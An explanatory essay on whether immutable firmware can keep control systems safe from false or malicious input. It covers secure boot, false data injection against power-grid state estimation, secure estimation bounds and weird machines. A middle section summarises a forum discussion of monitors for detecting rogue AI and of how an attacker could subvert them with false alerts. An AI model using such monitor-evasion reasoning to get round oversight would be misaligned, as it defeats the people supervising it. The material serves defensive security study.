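# Can Immutable Firmware Keep a System Safe from Corrupted or Malicious Input Data?

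## What immutable firmware guarantees and what is claimed for it

Firmware is software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power, and almost every electronic device contains some. According to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), firmware is often a permanent installation that nobody can change. Here, immutable firmware means a device's operating code, stored so that nobody can alter it after manufacture or installation. It is appealing for security because an intruder who gets into the device cannot rewrite its program.

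A program's behavior also depends on its input data, which is everything it reads while running: sensor readings, commands, settings, stored state, files and messages. Even when the firmware is immutable, any of this data can be wrong, and some of it can come from an attacker.

Many devices that look fixed run firmware that can be changed. *Is Hardware More Secure than Software?* (Zhao and Lie, 2020) describes how disks, keyboards, network cards and even processors have come to depend on firmware that software can replace. The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* treats changeable firmware as typical for the parts of a PC, server or network switch. Immutability therefore has to be established for each device.

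### How manufacturers fix code in place

Mask ROM (read-only memory) is the most literal way to make firmware immutable. The manufacturer builds the program into the chip with the masks that define its layers, so each bit is stored as the presence or absence of a connection. No electrical signal can change the program afterwards, so correcting one instruction means making new chips.

One-time-programmable memory leaves the factory blank. The device maker writes it once, typically by burning out tiny fuses or breaking down a thin layer of insulation, and the written bits cannot be reset. Bits that are still blank can sometimes be written later, so careful designers also lock the memory after the first write.

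Write-protected flash is ordinary rewritable memory with a lock, which may be a pin on the chip, a bit in a control register, or a rule about which software may write. Anyone who gets past the lock can rewrite the memory. Zhao and Lie note that many PC motherboards let only System Management Mode, a highly privileged processor mode, write to the flash chip that holds the boot firmware, but researchers have been finding ways into that mode since 2008.

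The non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, and two of its entries distinguish immutable memory from memory that can be rewritten. MITRE's *CWE-1282* credits ROM, fuses and one-time-programmable memory with "strong integrity guarantees", and lists storing supposedly immutable data in writable memory as a weakness. MITRE's *CWE-1326* points out that anyone with a flash programmer, a tool that writes directly to the chip, can replace boot code held in flash. The same entry includes an example from a deliberately flawed chip design used in a 2019 hacking competition. The design's boot ROM module accepted write requests despite its name, so a write could change the boot instructions. The fix was to delete the write path.

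### Secure boot checks code that can still change

Unlike immutability, secure boot leaves the code replaceable but checks a digital signature before running it. The manufacturer signs each firmware image with a private key. At power-on, a small piece of trusted code uses the matching public key to verify the first firmware component, and runs it only if the signature is valid. That component then checks the next. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes this sequence in a server, from a hardware root of trust (the element on which every later check depends) through the boot firmware to the operating system's loader and kernel.

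Secure boot limits who can change the code, whereas immutable storage prevents any change. Secure boot also needs something immutable to start from. MITRE describes a device that keeps its boot code in ROM but its public key in flash. An attacker who replaces the key can make the device accept other code, because the ROM then checks the code against the wrong key. NIST warns that someone who steals the manufacturer's private key can also sign harmful firmware that passes every check.

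In return, secure boot allows repair. A manufacturer that finds a flaw can sign a corrected version, whereas a flaw in unpatchable boot code stays for the life of the chip. MITRE wants authenticated patching even for components such as ROM, and Zhao and Lie conclude that the benefits of updatable firmware may outweigh its dangers. Their example is a variant of Spectre, a processor vulnerability, that lies in the hardware logic, which no firmware update can change. People disagree about whether to put more emphasis on preventing changes or on being able to fix flaws, and many devices compromise with a small immutable root and a large remainder of signed firmware that can be updated.

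### What the guarantee covers

Immutable firmware guarantees that the code stored at any time $t$ after installation, $C_t$, is identical to the code the manufacturer installed, $C_0$.

Immutable firmware stops a serious class of attack, in which an attacker writes new code into a device's storage, and a restart returns the device to its original instructions. Zhao and Lie describe a flaw, published in 2018, that allowed such an attack on two models of solid-state drive. Undocumented vendor commands let software replace the drive's firmware, after which malicious code could intercept all data passing to and from the disk. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove this code, because it was in the drive's firmware. They also recount how researchers reprogrammed USB devices so that an innocent-looking accessory could act as a keyboard and send malicious keystrokes to any machine it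 was plugged into. Of the 52 USB chip families those researchers examined, only one had any defence.

Immutability protects the stored copy of firmware, but not necessarily the code being executed. Some firmware copies itself into ordinary working memory before it runs. A memory corruption flaw, which lets input overwrite memory it was not meant to reach, can then alter the running copy or the variables it depends on, even though the original is immutable. A device that executes directly from ROM protects its instructions better, but its variables must still be in writable memory.

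A restart does not clear everything either. NIST uses the term "critical data" for settings and policies that survive a loss of power and modify how the device behaves. An attacker who cannot make altered code persist may still be able to change these settings, which the original code will read at the next start.

Zhao and Lie define immutability more broadly, as the ability of a function's properties to resist change from the original design. A program in ROM can fail to be immutable under that definition, because corrupted memory can change what the program does even though its bits stay the same. They argue that only hardware is truly immutable. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates the state of the code from the behaviour of the device.

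Immutability does not guarantee that the code was correct to begin with or that the inputs are true. It preserves mistakes and sabotage as reliably as correct code. Zhao and Lie note, for example, that software usually cannot remove a malicious circuit that a manufacturer has built into a chip. The same instructions produce different outputs from different inputs, and an engineer who knows that the code is unchanged ($C_t = C_0$) still does not know which inputs will arrive.

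### The control loop and its inputs

Wrong inputs matter most when a computer controls physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world, such as industrial plant, building automation and transport. It stresses that the logic in these systems has direct physical effects, and that the risks include harm to human life.

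Most such systems run a control loop. A sensor measures some quantity. A controller, which is a computer, compares the measurement with the value the operator commanded, computes a correction, and sends it to an actuator, such as a valve, motor or control surface. The actuator changes the quantity, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats.

A water tank's controller adjusts an inlet valve until the measured level equals a target $r$. If the true level is $y$ and the sensor's error is $\delta$, the measurement is $y + \delta$. The controller settles when $y + \delta = r$, so the true level is then $y = r - \delta$. With a target of 2.0 metres and a sensor that reads half a metre low, the water would settle at 2.5 metres. If the rim is at 2.3 metres, the tank overflows even though every instruction ran exactly as written. This counts as unsafe behaviour, meaning an output that takes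 the controlled system outside limits stated in advance, whether or not the code ran as written.

The inputs to such a loop are of several kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

- Sensor readings describe the world. A broken instrument can falsify them, and so can someone who interferes with the instrument or its wiring.
- Commands describe what an operator or another machine wants: open this valve, hold that speed.
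- Settings include calibration values, targets and alarm thresholds. NIST lists unauthorised changes to commands and alarm thresholds among the incidents that could damage equipment or endanger life.
- Stored state is what the code keeps from one cycle, or one start, to the next. A solid-state drive keeps a record of how worn its memory cells are, and losing data of this sort can put a device permanently out of service.
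- Files and messages have an internal structure that the code must take apart before it can use them, and the taking apart is itself a place for errors.

Designers can partly choose what counts as code and what counts as data. NIST counts values written into the firmware image as part of the code. A maximum pressure held in a settings file is input data, and an attacker may be able to raise it. Compiling that maximum into ROM prevents the attacker from changing it, but also prevents an engineer from correcting it if it turns out to be too high. Immutability therefore contributes directly to safety in this case, provided the compiled value is correct.

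The usual protection for data that must stay changeable is an interface that checks each change before storing it. The check catches malformed entries, but NIST acknowledges that an attacker may use the same interface to make changes that are "well-formed, but incorrect". Such changes are false input, which is data in a valid form that misstates the world or the operator's wishes, through fault or attack.

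### The claim that such systems cannot be hacked

An unusually strong claim for fixed code comes from a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) had imagined an "AI immune system" consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would disable any equipment apparently running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AI had rewritten systems to be unhackable even by attacks such as Rowhammer. In Rowhammer, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so many times that bits flip in neighbouring rows, including rows the program isn't allowed to access.

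The commenter "anonymousaisafety" replied that engineers can already build, without superhuman help, systems that are effectively "not able to be hacked". For Rowhammer to work, the commenter explained, the attacker must know the exact hardware and software, the memory chips and any error-correcting code, and which bits to flip. The target must run the attacker's program without interruption for minutes to days. It must not scrub its memory (check and correct it at intervals) quickly enough to undo the damage, must have no redundant hardware, and must not crash while its bits are flipping. Remote versions usually work by getting a web browser to run the attacker's script, and a satellite or a safety controller has no browser.

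The claim applies only to systems that meet all of these conditions:

- They use hardware built for the task, not general-purpose computers.
- Nobody can modify their code, which runs only from read-only memory.
- They have no means of executing code from outside.
- They have fault tolerance and redundancy in hardware, for instance three computers that compare their state and vote on a synchronised clock.
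- Their input and output are exceptionally limited.

Later replies in the thread added that the attacker must have no physical access, so the machines belong in a guarded building. Network equipment must discard unexpected traffic and limit the rate of the rest. Valid messages should have a fixed binary format and a fixed maximum size, and use authenticated encryption so the receiver can reject anything from a sender without the key. The keys should be stored in dedicated security hardware.

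This is a good argument against Rowhammer, because an attack that needs to run its own program on the target fails if the target cannot run one. The commenter also considered Nethammer, a variant that flips bits through network traffic alone, and argued that its attacker cannot choose which bits flip and that rate limits defeat it. All of this is an engineer's reasoning from experience, not the result of testing a finished system. The firmware may also be less immutable than the word suggests. The commenter described an external debugging tool writing the program into the device's ROM, which by the distinctions above sounds more like locked flash than mask ROM. If so, the guards on the door help keep the code fixed.

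More importantly, the read-only memory provides little of the protection. Several of the conditions keep hostile data away from the machine, and they would do the same for a machine with ordinary rewritable code. They also do less against data that is false but not hostile. Authenticated encryption establishes who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, so the system will accept readings from a miscalibrated sensor with a valid key. When three computers vote, two will outvote one with a flipped bit, but if all three receive the same wrong reading, they will agree on it.

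The commenter came close to this point when another participant asked about a machine that monitors for rogue AI. Such a machine has to read traffic that the adversary writes, so it cannot discard everything unexpected. The commenter proposed a layered design in which a cluster of computers would inspect the traffic. Each computer could alert a central supervisor only through a simple separate device that sends messages in one fixed format, so a compromised computer could change the fields of an alert but send nothing else. Each would also send a "heartbeat", perhaps a hundred times a second, so that the supervisor would notice a crash. Engineers would test the supervisor against the possible variations of the alert message, and a person would review every alert before anyone acted on it.

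The commenter conceded that even then an attacker might take over one of the inspecting computers and raise a false alert, and the human reviewer might not recognise it as false. The response would then go to a place the attacker chose. The harm would depend on the response, which in the commenter's example was a missile. Detection can also fail without an intrusion, because a method with any margin of error will sometimes miss what it is looking for. The other participant objected that a detector with fixed code must solve a very hard problem correctly from the start, because nobody updates it.

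The claim and the concession are consistent because a system can be unsafe without being hacked. The supervisor in this design could run its original code exactly as written and still pass on a false alarm.

### Three routes from data to harm

Input data can lead a device with immutable firmware into unsafe behaviour by three routes.

1. False input reaches code that works as written. The overflowing tank is a case of this, and so is the false alert. There is no flaw in the program to find or repair, and the stored code is irrelevant to the attack except that it does what its designers intended.

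2. Input exploits a flaw in the code. The UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard for PC boot firmware, lists maliciously crafted input among the main threat areas for firmware, with the buffer overflow (input longer than the space reserved for it, which spills into neighbouring memory) as its example. Zhao and Lie describe a case from 2015 in System Management Mode. The privileged code accepted a memory address from outside and used it without checking, and an attacker could supply an address that made the code overwrite its own protected memory. Immutable storage keeps the original instructions safe through such an attack. It also keeps the flaw.

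3. The code is built to interpret its input as instructions. A web browser runs the scripts that a page sends it. A PC's boot firmware may load a program from an add-in card and execute it on the main processor. In both cases obeying the input is the intended function, and the interpreter can sit in perfect, unalterable ROM while whoever supplies the input decides what the machine does. The natural remedy is code-data separation, meaning any arrangement that stops input data from being executed or obeyed as instructions, but a device whose purpose is to follow instructions in its input can adopt it only in part.

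## The theoretical case that fixed code does not settle behaviour

Control engineers describe a controller as a function:

$$u = f(y, r, s)$$

Here $y$ stands for the sensor readings, $r$ for the commands, $s$ for the stored state, and $u$ for the output that goes to the actuators. The same code contains a rule for updating $s$ at the end of each cycle. Immutable firmware fixes $f$ and the update rule but not $y$, $r$ or $s$, so someone who cannot change $f$ may still be able to choose $u$.

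The formula leaves out time. *Deriving Cyber-security Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems* (Laddaga, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) lists what a working control loop needs. The readings must reach the controller unmodified, the controller must calculate correctly, its signals must reach the actuators unchanged, the actuators must respond correctly, and each cycle must finish within a time that depends on the physics of the equipment. Immutable firmware protects only the controller's calculation. An attacker can still make a correct calculation come too late by flooding the network or loading the processor with other work.

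### When fixed code is enough

Immutability is enough for safety if $f$ is safe for every input that an attacker or a fault can supply. This means that whenever the equipment is within its limits, the output $f(y, r, s)$ must keep it there for any input that could arrive in that state, true or false. Testing $f$ only with true readings covers a much smaller set of cases.

How demanding this is depends on how much the attacker can control. If the attacker can supply any reading at any time, every output that $f$ can produce for some reading can occur in every state, so all of those outputs must be safe in every state. Some equipment meets this requirement. A heater may be too weak to overheat a room even if it never switches off, and a tank may have an overflow pipe that drains water as fast as the inlet supplies it. The sensor then affects comfort or cost, but not safety.

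A limit compiled into ROM, such as a maximum pressure, is enough only if one value suits every situation. If a motor sometimes needs 60% of its power, and 60% is dangerous at other times, the controller needs a reading to tell which situation it is in. A false reading can then cause it to apply 60% when that is dangerous. Many controllers have this problem, because sensors are usually fitted when the right output depends on the state of the equipment.

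If $f$ is unsafe for some inputs, immutability preserves the flaw, and an attacker who finds a dangerous input can use it on every copy of the device. If engineers have proved that no such input exists, the proof stays valid as long as the equipment stays the same.

### A tank with a false level reading

A second water tank, this time with an inlet that is either open or shut, shows how quickly a false reading can cause a flood and why simple checks miss it. The tank's rim is at 10 m. The controller opens the inlet when the level sensor reads below 6 m and closes it otherwise. While the inlet is open, the water rises by 0.05 m per second. A fault or an attacker then makes the sensor read 5 m low.

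When the true level is 6 m, an accurate sensor would read 6 m and the inlet would be shut. The faulty sensor reads 1 m, so the controller opens the inlet. The water rises the remaining 4 m to the rim in $4/0.05 = 80$ seconds. At that moment the sensor reads 5 m, an ordinary level for this tank and still below 6 m, so the inlet stays open and the tank overflows. The controller would close the inlet only at a true level of 11 m, a metre above the rim.

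A check that readings lie between 0 and 10 m would accept everything the sensor reported during those 80 seconds. A check for sudden jumps might catch the fall from 6 m to 1 m, but an attacker could avoid the jump by waiting until the true level is 5.9 m, with the inlet open, and from then on reporting a level that rises by only 0.001 m per second. The water would reach the rim 82 seconds later, with the reported level at 5.98 m and the inlet still open. To catch this, the code has to compare the reading with something else, such as the rise it expects from an open inlet.

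The other inputs can do the same damage. If the 6 m threshold is part of the stored state and an attacker changes it to 11 m, the tank overflows even with an accurate sensor. Security researchers call this a data-only attack, because it alters a variable and leaves the code and its order of execution intact. A forged command to hold the inlet open also makes the tank overflow if the code obeys such commands without checking the level.

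Separating code from data makes no difference in any of these cases. A Harvard architecture, which has separate memories for instructions and data, stops the processor from executing the number 5 as an instruction, but the attack works without this. The processor treats 5 as the water level, as the programmer intended, even though the actual level is different.

Laddaga and colleagues make the same point with a heating system. If an attacker makes the temperature readings too low, "a perfectly correct controller" will supply more and more heat. They also tested a design tool on a model of an aircraft autopilot, under assumptions that come close to immutable firmware. The attacker knew the whole design and could reach the system by internet and radio, but had no physical access and could not modify the hardware or software during development or deployment. The tool takes a list of properties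 that should always hold, starts from the failure of one, and works backwards to the attacks that could have caused it.

Laddaga and colleagues give the example of a small drone that navigates by GPS and radio beacons. Their tool found that false signals at either receiver, or someone intercepting the link to the flight controls, could make the drone leave its planned route. For the autopilot in the test, the tool turned 17 desired properties into five security requirements, and an independent team judged them necessary and sufficient under the agreed rules. The only requirement the paper quotes, authenticating the cellular link to the ground station, protects an input. The test covered a single small model, and the paper leaves larger systems to future work.

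### Fixed code that runs writable programs

The tank controller only compares its input with a number. Other programs, such as a web browser running a page's scripts, treat their input as instructions. The argument is stronger for these programs because fixed code plus writable data can amount to a new program.

The argument comes from the theory of Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer. A Turing machine has a fixed table of rules and a tape on which it reads and writes symbols. The table corresponds to code and the tape to data, and in an ordinary Turing machine the two are quite separate. But some tables are universal. If the tape holds a description $p$ of another machine, together with that machine's input $x$, a universal machine $U$ produces whatever the other machine would have produced:

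$$U(p, x) = p(x)$$

Replacing $p$ with $p'$ changes the result as thoroughly as building a different machine would, without changing the table. If $U$ is in mask ROM and $p$ is in ordinary memory, the device can therefore end up running a program the manufacturer never saw.

Industrial controllers can be designed to work this way. Laddaga and colleagues describe controllers whose built-in management web server has the privileges to change process settings and install new control programs. If the firmware were in ROM but the control programs were in writable memory, an attacker who took over the web server could still replace a control program.

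A program can also become an interpreter by accident, as Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) explains. The programmer means to build a machine with a set of states and a rule for moving between them on each input. The actual program emulates this intended machine on a real processor, which is normally either in a state that corresponds to an intended one or on its way between two such states. Dullien calls any other state a "weird state", and programming errors are the most common cause. In a weird state, the original instructions keep running, but they transform the memory in ways nobody planned, and the attacker's further inputs select among these transformations. The inputs have become a program for an unintended computer, or "weird machine", built entirely out of the original code. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and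 colleagues, 2019) traces such machines to the gap between the program the programmer had in mind and the implementation that runs.

Dullien's example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, and releases a secret only to someone who submits its password. An attacker who sends $n$ messages should have at most an $n/2^{32}$ chance of obtaining a given secret, no better than guessing. The server runs on a simple imaginary processor with a Harvard architecture, so the attacker cannot add or alter instructions.

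Dullien wrote two versions of the server. One keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from end to end. The other uses linked lists, in which each entry holds the address of the next. He then let the attacker flip any one bit of memory. The attacker can exploit the linked-list version, but Dullien proves that the array version is immune. The reason, in outline, is that corrupting the array only changes a stored number, while corrupting an address in a linked list makes the program read and write somewhere else.

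Dullien shows that careful design can make a program safe even against an attacker who corrupts its memory. He also concludes that programs become exploitable at a much lower level of complexity than most people assume, and that forcing a program to follow its permitted order of execution does not make it secure. Attackers have exploited an image compression format in this way, packing a virtual machine into what looked like a GIF. One response is to restrict what programs accept as input. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* describes an effort called LangSec, which aims to eliminate whole classes of input-related bugs and the weird machines they create.

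A simple controller need not be an interpreter. The tank controller compares one number with another and produces one of two outputs. If its threshold is in ROM and the comparison contains no memory flaw, no sequence of readings will make it do anything else. Some people conclude that truly immutable programs are impossible, because so many systems turn out to be able to run arbitrary programs, but a controller like this one is an exception.

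But an attacker who wants to flood the tank doesn't need an interpreter. Readings below 6 m open the inlet and all others close it, so whoever controls the reading already controls the inlet, and running a new program would give them nothing extra. The interpreter argument matters more for devices with a wide range of possible outputs, such as those that can send messages to other machines.

### Biba's rule and the control loop

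An obvious remedy is to stop trusted outputs from depending on untrusted inputs. Kenneth Biba formalised this rule in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE paper written for a US Air Force project on shared military computers.

Biba considered a subsystem to have integrity if it can be trusted to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, and he stated that this implies nothing about whether the behaviour is good. He named three ways one subsystem might improperly change another's behaviour: "the supplying of false data", calling its functions improperly, and modifying it directly. Immutable firmware prevents only direct modification of the code.

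Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, and the version of his rule that fits a controller best works as follows. When a program reads data, its own level drops to that of the data if the data's level is lower:

$$i_{\text{after}}(\text{program}) = \min\big(i_{\text{before}}(\text{program}),\; i(\text{data})\big)$$

A program may then modify only things at or below its own current level. Suppose that information passes along a chain, with one program reading item $o_1$ and writing $o_2$, another reading $o_2$ and writing $o_3$, and so on. No step can raise the level, so the last item's level cannot be higher than the first's:

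$$i(o_{n+1}) \le i(o_1)$$

An output can therefore be no more trustworthy than the inputs behind it.

A control loop is a chain of this kind, from the sensor through the controller to the actuator. The tank's inlet valve deserves a high integrity level, because moving it wrongly causes a flood, while a water-level sensor at the end of an unguarded cable deserves a low one. Under Biba's rule, the controller drops to the low level as soon as it reads the sensor, and may no longer move the valve. Biba complained of the rule's "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can lock itself out of things it needs until it restarts. The strict form of the rule, which is the best known, keeps each program's level fixed and forbids it to read anything lower. The controller may then still move the valve but may not read the sensor.

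So the designer of a controller has to break the rule or vouch for the sensors. Vouching means giving the readings a high integrity level and justifying it with measures such as guarding the sensor and its wiring, authenticating its messages and checking its calibration. The designer can break the rule in a controlled way by letting a checking program read an untrusted value and pass it on as trusted, but safety then depends on the check. Biba also considered a milder version of the rule, in which the level of whatever a program modifies falls along with the program's. The valve would still move, but its position would be marked as low integrity. He thought this poorly suited to computer systems because it reveals improper changes but doesn't prevent them.

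Trustworthy inputs aren't enough either. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's model, points out that a program can introduce bad data without having read any, whereas it cannot leak a secret it has never read. Integrity therefore always requires some trust in the program. Once engineers have established that trust, immutability helps maintain it. Irvine's *The Data Integrity Capacity of Secure Systems* applies similar reasoning to components and finds that systems built from low-assurance commercial parts are suitable only for data whose integrity is no higher than that of the software in those parts.

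### False readings that agree with each other

Verifying that every sensor can be trusted is expensive in a large system, so operators often take redundant measurements instead and check that they agree. Electricity grid operators do this on a large scale. A control centre collects readings from hundreds or thousands of meters and uses them to estimate the state of the grid, a process called state estimation. Operators then use the estimate to decide, for example, how much power a generator should produce.

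Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can defeat the usual check. They used the simplified linear model of a grid that engineers call the DC model:

$$z = Hx + e$$

The vector $x$ holds the $n$ unknown state variables, $z$ holds the $m$ meter readings, and $e$ holds the meters' random errors. The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the state, which follows from the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. The control centre finds the best-fitting state by weighted least squares, with a matrix $W$ that gives more weight to the more accurate meters:

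$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z$$

It then calculates the residual $z - H\hat{x}$, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. If the length of the residual exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad. Engineers choose $\tau$ so that ordinary meter errors rarely set off the alarm.

Now let the attacker add a vector $a$ to the readings, choosing $a = Hc$ for some non-zero vector $c$. The new estimate is

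$$\hat{x}_{\text{bad}} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The estimate has moved by $c$, which can be as large as the attacker likes, but the residual is unchanged. If the honest readings would have passed the check, the false ones pass too, because the residual measures only how far the readings are from a set that some state could have produced. The attacker has shifted the readings just as a real change of state would, so they agree with each other as well as they did before.

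A small example makes this concrete. Two meters measure the same flow $x$ and a third measures twice that flow, so $H = (1, 1, 2)^T$. All three are equally accurate, and they read $(10, 10, 20)$. The estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1 \cdot 10 + 1 \cdot 10 + 2 \cdot 20}{1^2 + 1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{60}{6} = 10,$$

with a residual of zero. An attacker with $c = 3$ adds $(3, 3, 6)$, which gives readings of $(13, 13, 26)$. The estimate becomes $78/6 = 13$, and the residual is still zero.

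A less careful attacker changes only the first meter, so the readings are $(13, 10, 20)$. The estimate is now $63/6 = 10.5$ and the residual is $(2.5, -0.5, -1)$, with a length of about 2.7. With accurate meters and a sensible threshold, this sets off the alarm, and the attacker has moved the estimate by only half a unit.

In this example the attacker has to change all three meters. Liu and colleagues proved that in a system with $m$ meters and $n$ unknowns, an attacker who controls any $m - n + 1$ meters can mount an undetectable attack. Because of the redundant measurements, the false data must satisfy $m - n$ independent conditions, and an attacker who can adjust more meters than there are conditions can always find a solution. With three meters and one unknown, $m - n + 1$ is 3.

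Real grids are more exposed than this suggests, because most entries of $H$ are zero. Each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby state variables, so changing one variable affects only a few readings. Liu and colleagues ran simulations on standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses (the points where lines meet). The largest grid had 1,122 meters, and the general guarantee applies only if an attacker controls more than 800 of them. But putting a chosen error into one chosen variable took only 10 meters in most cases, and attacking the weakest spot took only 4. An ordinary PC found a four-meter attack on this grid in about a tenth of a second.

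An attacker who cannot choose which meters to compromise does much worse. When Liu and colleagues picked 30% of the meters at random, an undetectable attack was possible about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid and about 10% of the time on the 118-bus grid. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that such attacks generally require coordinated changes to several measurements, but that the structure of $H$ sometimes lets an attacker succeed by changing only a few.

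The derivation involves no change to the control centre's software, so an estimator in mask ROM would also output $\hat{x} + c$ instead of $\hat{x}$ when given the false readings. The result also doesn't depend on a badly chosen threshold, since tightening $\tau$ would reject genuine and false readings at the same rate.

### What the false-data result assumes

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows $H$ and can alter the chosen meters, or their readings on the way to the control centre. They admit that both are difficult. Power companies usually keep their grid's configuration secret, but they point out that a commercial mapping service covered the major plants, substations and lines of North America, and that an attacker might learn more from satellite photographs or by deceiving employees. The attacker doesn't need to know the current readings, because $Hc$ does not depend on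 them.

The simulations also end once the estimate is wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that the error could grow in later stages and lead to a blackout, but they did not simulate those stages, and the outcome depends largely on what operators and other programs do with the estimate.

The linear model is another assumption. Real power flows follow nonlinear equations, $z = h(x) + e$, but the same attack still works if the attacker adds $a = h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x})$. The state $\hat{x} + c$ then fits the false readings exactly as well as $\hat{x}$ fitted the true ones, so the best-fitting state cannot have a larger residual than before. This attack is harder, though, because $a$ depends on $\hat{x}$, so the attacker has to know at least part of the current state.

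Later researchers examined each of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) lists work on nonlinear estimation, attackers with incomplete knowledge of the network, and the consequences for generator control and electricity markets. *Designing False Data Injection attacks penetrating AC-based Bad Data Detection System* (2020) focuses on attacks on the nonlinear version of the check.

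The operator can defend against this attack by protecting enough meters to determine the whole state on their own. Any non-zero $c$ would then have to change at least one protected reading, which the attacker cannot do. The operator needs to protect at least $n$ meters, in well-chosen places. In the three-meter example, protecting any one meter is enough. The operator still has to ensure the integrity of some inputs, as Biba's rule would require, but redundancy among the meters reduces the number.

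### Why fewer than half the sensors may be false

A grid operator who detects an attack can sometimes discard a doubtful estimate and wait, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its controller must also recover the true state while some sensors report false values. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly when this recovery is possible.

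In their model, the system's state changes from step to step according to a known matrix $A$, and $p$ sensors observe it through a known matrix $C$:

$$x^{(t+1)} = A x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

Here $e^{(t)}$ is whatever the attacker adds. It is zero for uncompromised sensors and can be any number for the others. The attacker controls at most $q$ sensors, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender collects readings for $T$ steps and tries to work out the starting state, from which all later states follow.

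Fawzi and colleagues proved that some method can always recover the state if, and only if, every non-zero vector $d$ satisfies

$$\big|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cd) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAd) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}d)\,\big| > 2q,$$

where $\mathrm{supp}$ means the set of sensors whose entry is not zero. The vector $d$ is the difference between two possible starting states. In words, any two starting states must produce different readings on more than $2q$ sensors at some point during the $T$ steps. Since there are only $p$ sensors, $2q$ must be less than $p$, so the attacker must control fewer than half of them.

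Suppose an attacker controls two of four sensors and makes them consistently report a false state for as long as necessary, while the other two report the true state. The defender sees two pairs of sensors that disagree, and no calculation can determine which pair is correct.

The three-meter example illustrates the bound. Fawzi and colleagues' ideal method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. Given $(13, 10, 20)$, a flow of 10 requires one false meter and a flow of 13 requires two, so the method correctly picks 10, whereas least squares gave 10.5. If the attacker changes two meters to produce $(13, 10, 26)$, a flow of 13 requires only one false meter, so the method picks 13. The residual is large enough to show that something is wrong, but the method identifies the only untampered meter as false. Liu and colleagues mention the same problem with older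 ways of removing bad data, where several related errors can make a good measurement look like the worst one. With three meters, the defender can correct one false meter and detect two, but will not notice three coordinated ones.

A defender can correct false sensors only if they make up fewer than half of the total, and in some systems the limit is lower. If a variable affects only one sensor, an attacker who controls that sensor can misreport the variable at will, however many other sensors there are. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems do reach the limit of just under half, provided the defender collects readings for as many steps as there are state variables. Waiting helps because a change that one sensor misses at first may show up in its later readings. Collecting readings for more steps than there are state variables does not raise the number of false sensors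 the defender can correct.

The ceiling can also be hard to reach in practice, because finding the smallest set of false sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large cases. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors involved, but it sometimes corrects fewer false sensors.

A controller cannot avoid the problem by acting on the readings directly instead of first estimating the system's state. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if any control law can stabilise the system despite attacks on its sensors, the state can also be recovered despite those attacks. They also showed that a suitable local feedback loop can raise a system's resilience to the maximum, but in their scenario that loop receives uncorrupted readings, so some sensors again have to be trustworthy from the start.

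The exact condition holds under strict assumptions: the system is linear, the defender knows $A$ and $C$ perfectly, the honest sensors have no noise, and the attacker holds the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that capturing a sensor takes much longer than computing an estimate. Other assumptions favour the attacker. False readings can be arbitrarily large, and the defender has no prior knowledge of the state and no reason to trust one sensor more than another. A defender who knows that a particular sensor is honest, and that its readings alone are enough to determine the state, can recover the state even if all the other sensors are false.

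Later papers, including *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) and *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020), relax the assumptions about noise and linearity, but this cannot remove the limit. The argument with two stories does not depend on linearity, so it also applies to nonlinear systems, and noise only makes the stories harder to tell apart.

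The bound counts the sensors whose readings the attacker can change, which may be many more than the attacker has tampered with directly. Fawzi and colleagues note that attacking a sensor's communication link has the same effect as attacking the sensor. In the control systems that Laddaga and colleagues describe, the sensors feed a data concentrator, usually a programmable computer, which passes the readings to the controller. An attacker who takes over the concentrator can falsify all the readings, so ten sensors behind a single concentrator offer no more protection against this attack than one.

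## Experiments on machines whose code cannot be changed

The closest thing to a direct test of immutable firmware is an attack on a voting machine, the Sequoia AVC Advantage. Its design dates from the early 1980s, and New Jersey and Louisiana were still using later variants in 2009. All its software fits on three 64 kB chips that the running machine can read but not write. If the processor tries to fetch an instruction from working memory, a circuit on the motherboard interrupts it, and the machine displays an error and halts. The design therefore combines fixed code with strict code-data separation. In 2009 Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues, in *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?*, made one of these machines steal votes without changing any of its instructions. (A DRE is a direct-recording electronic voting machine, which stores votes electronically.)

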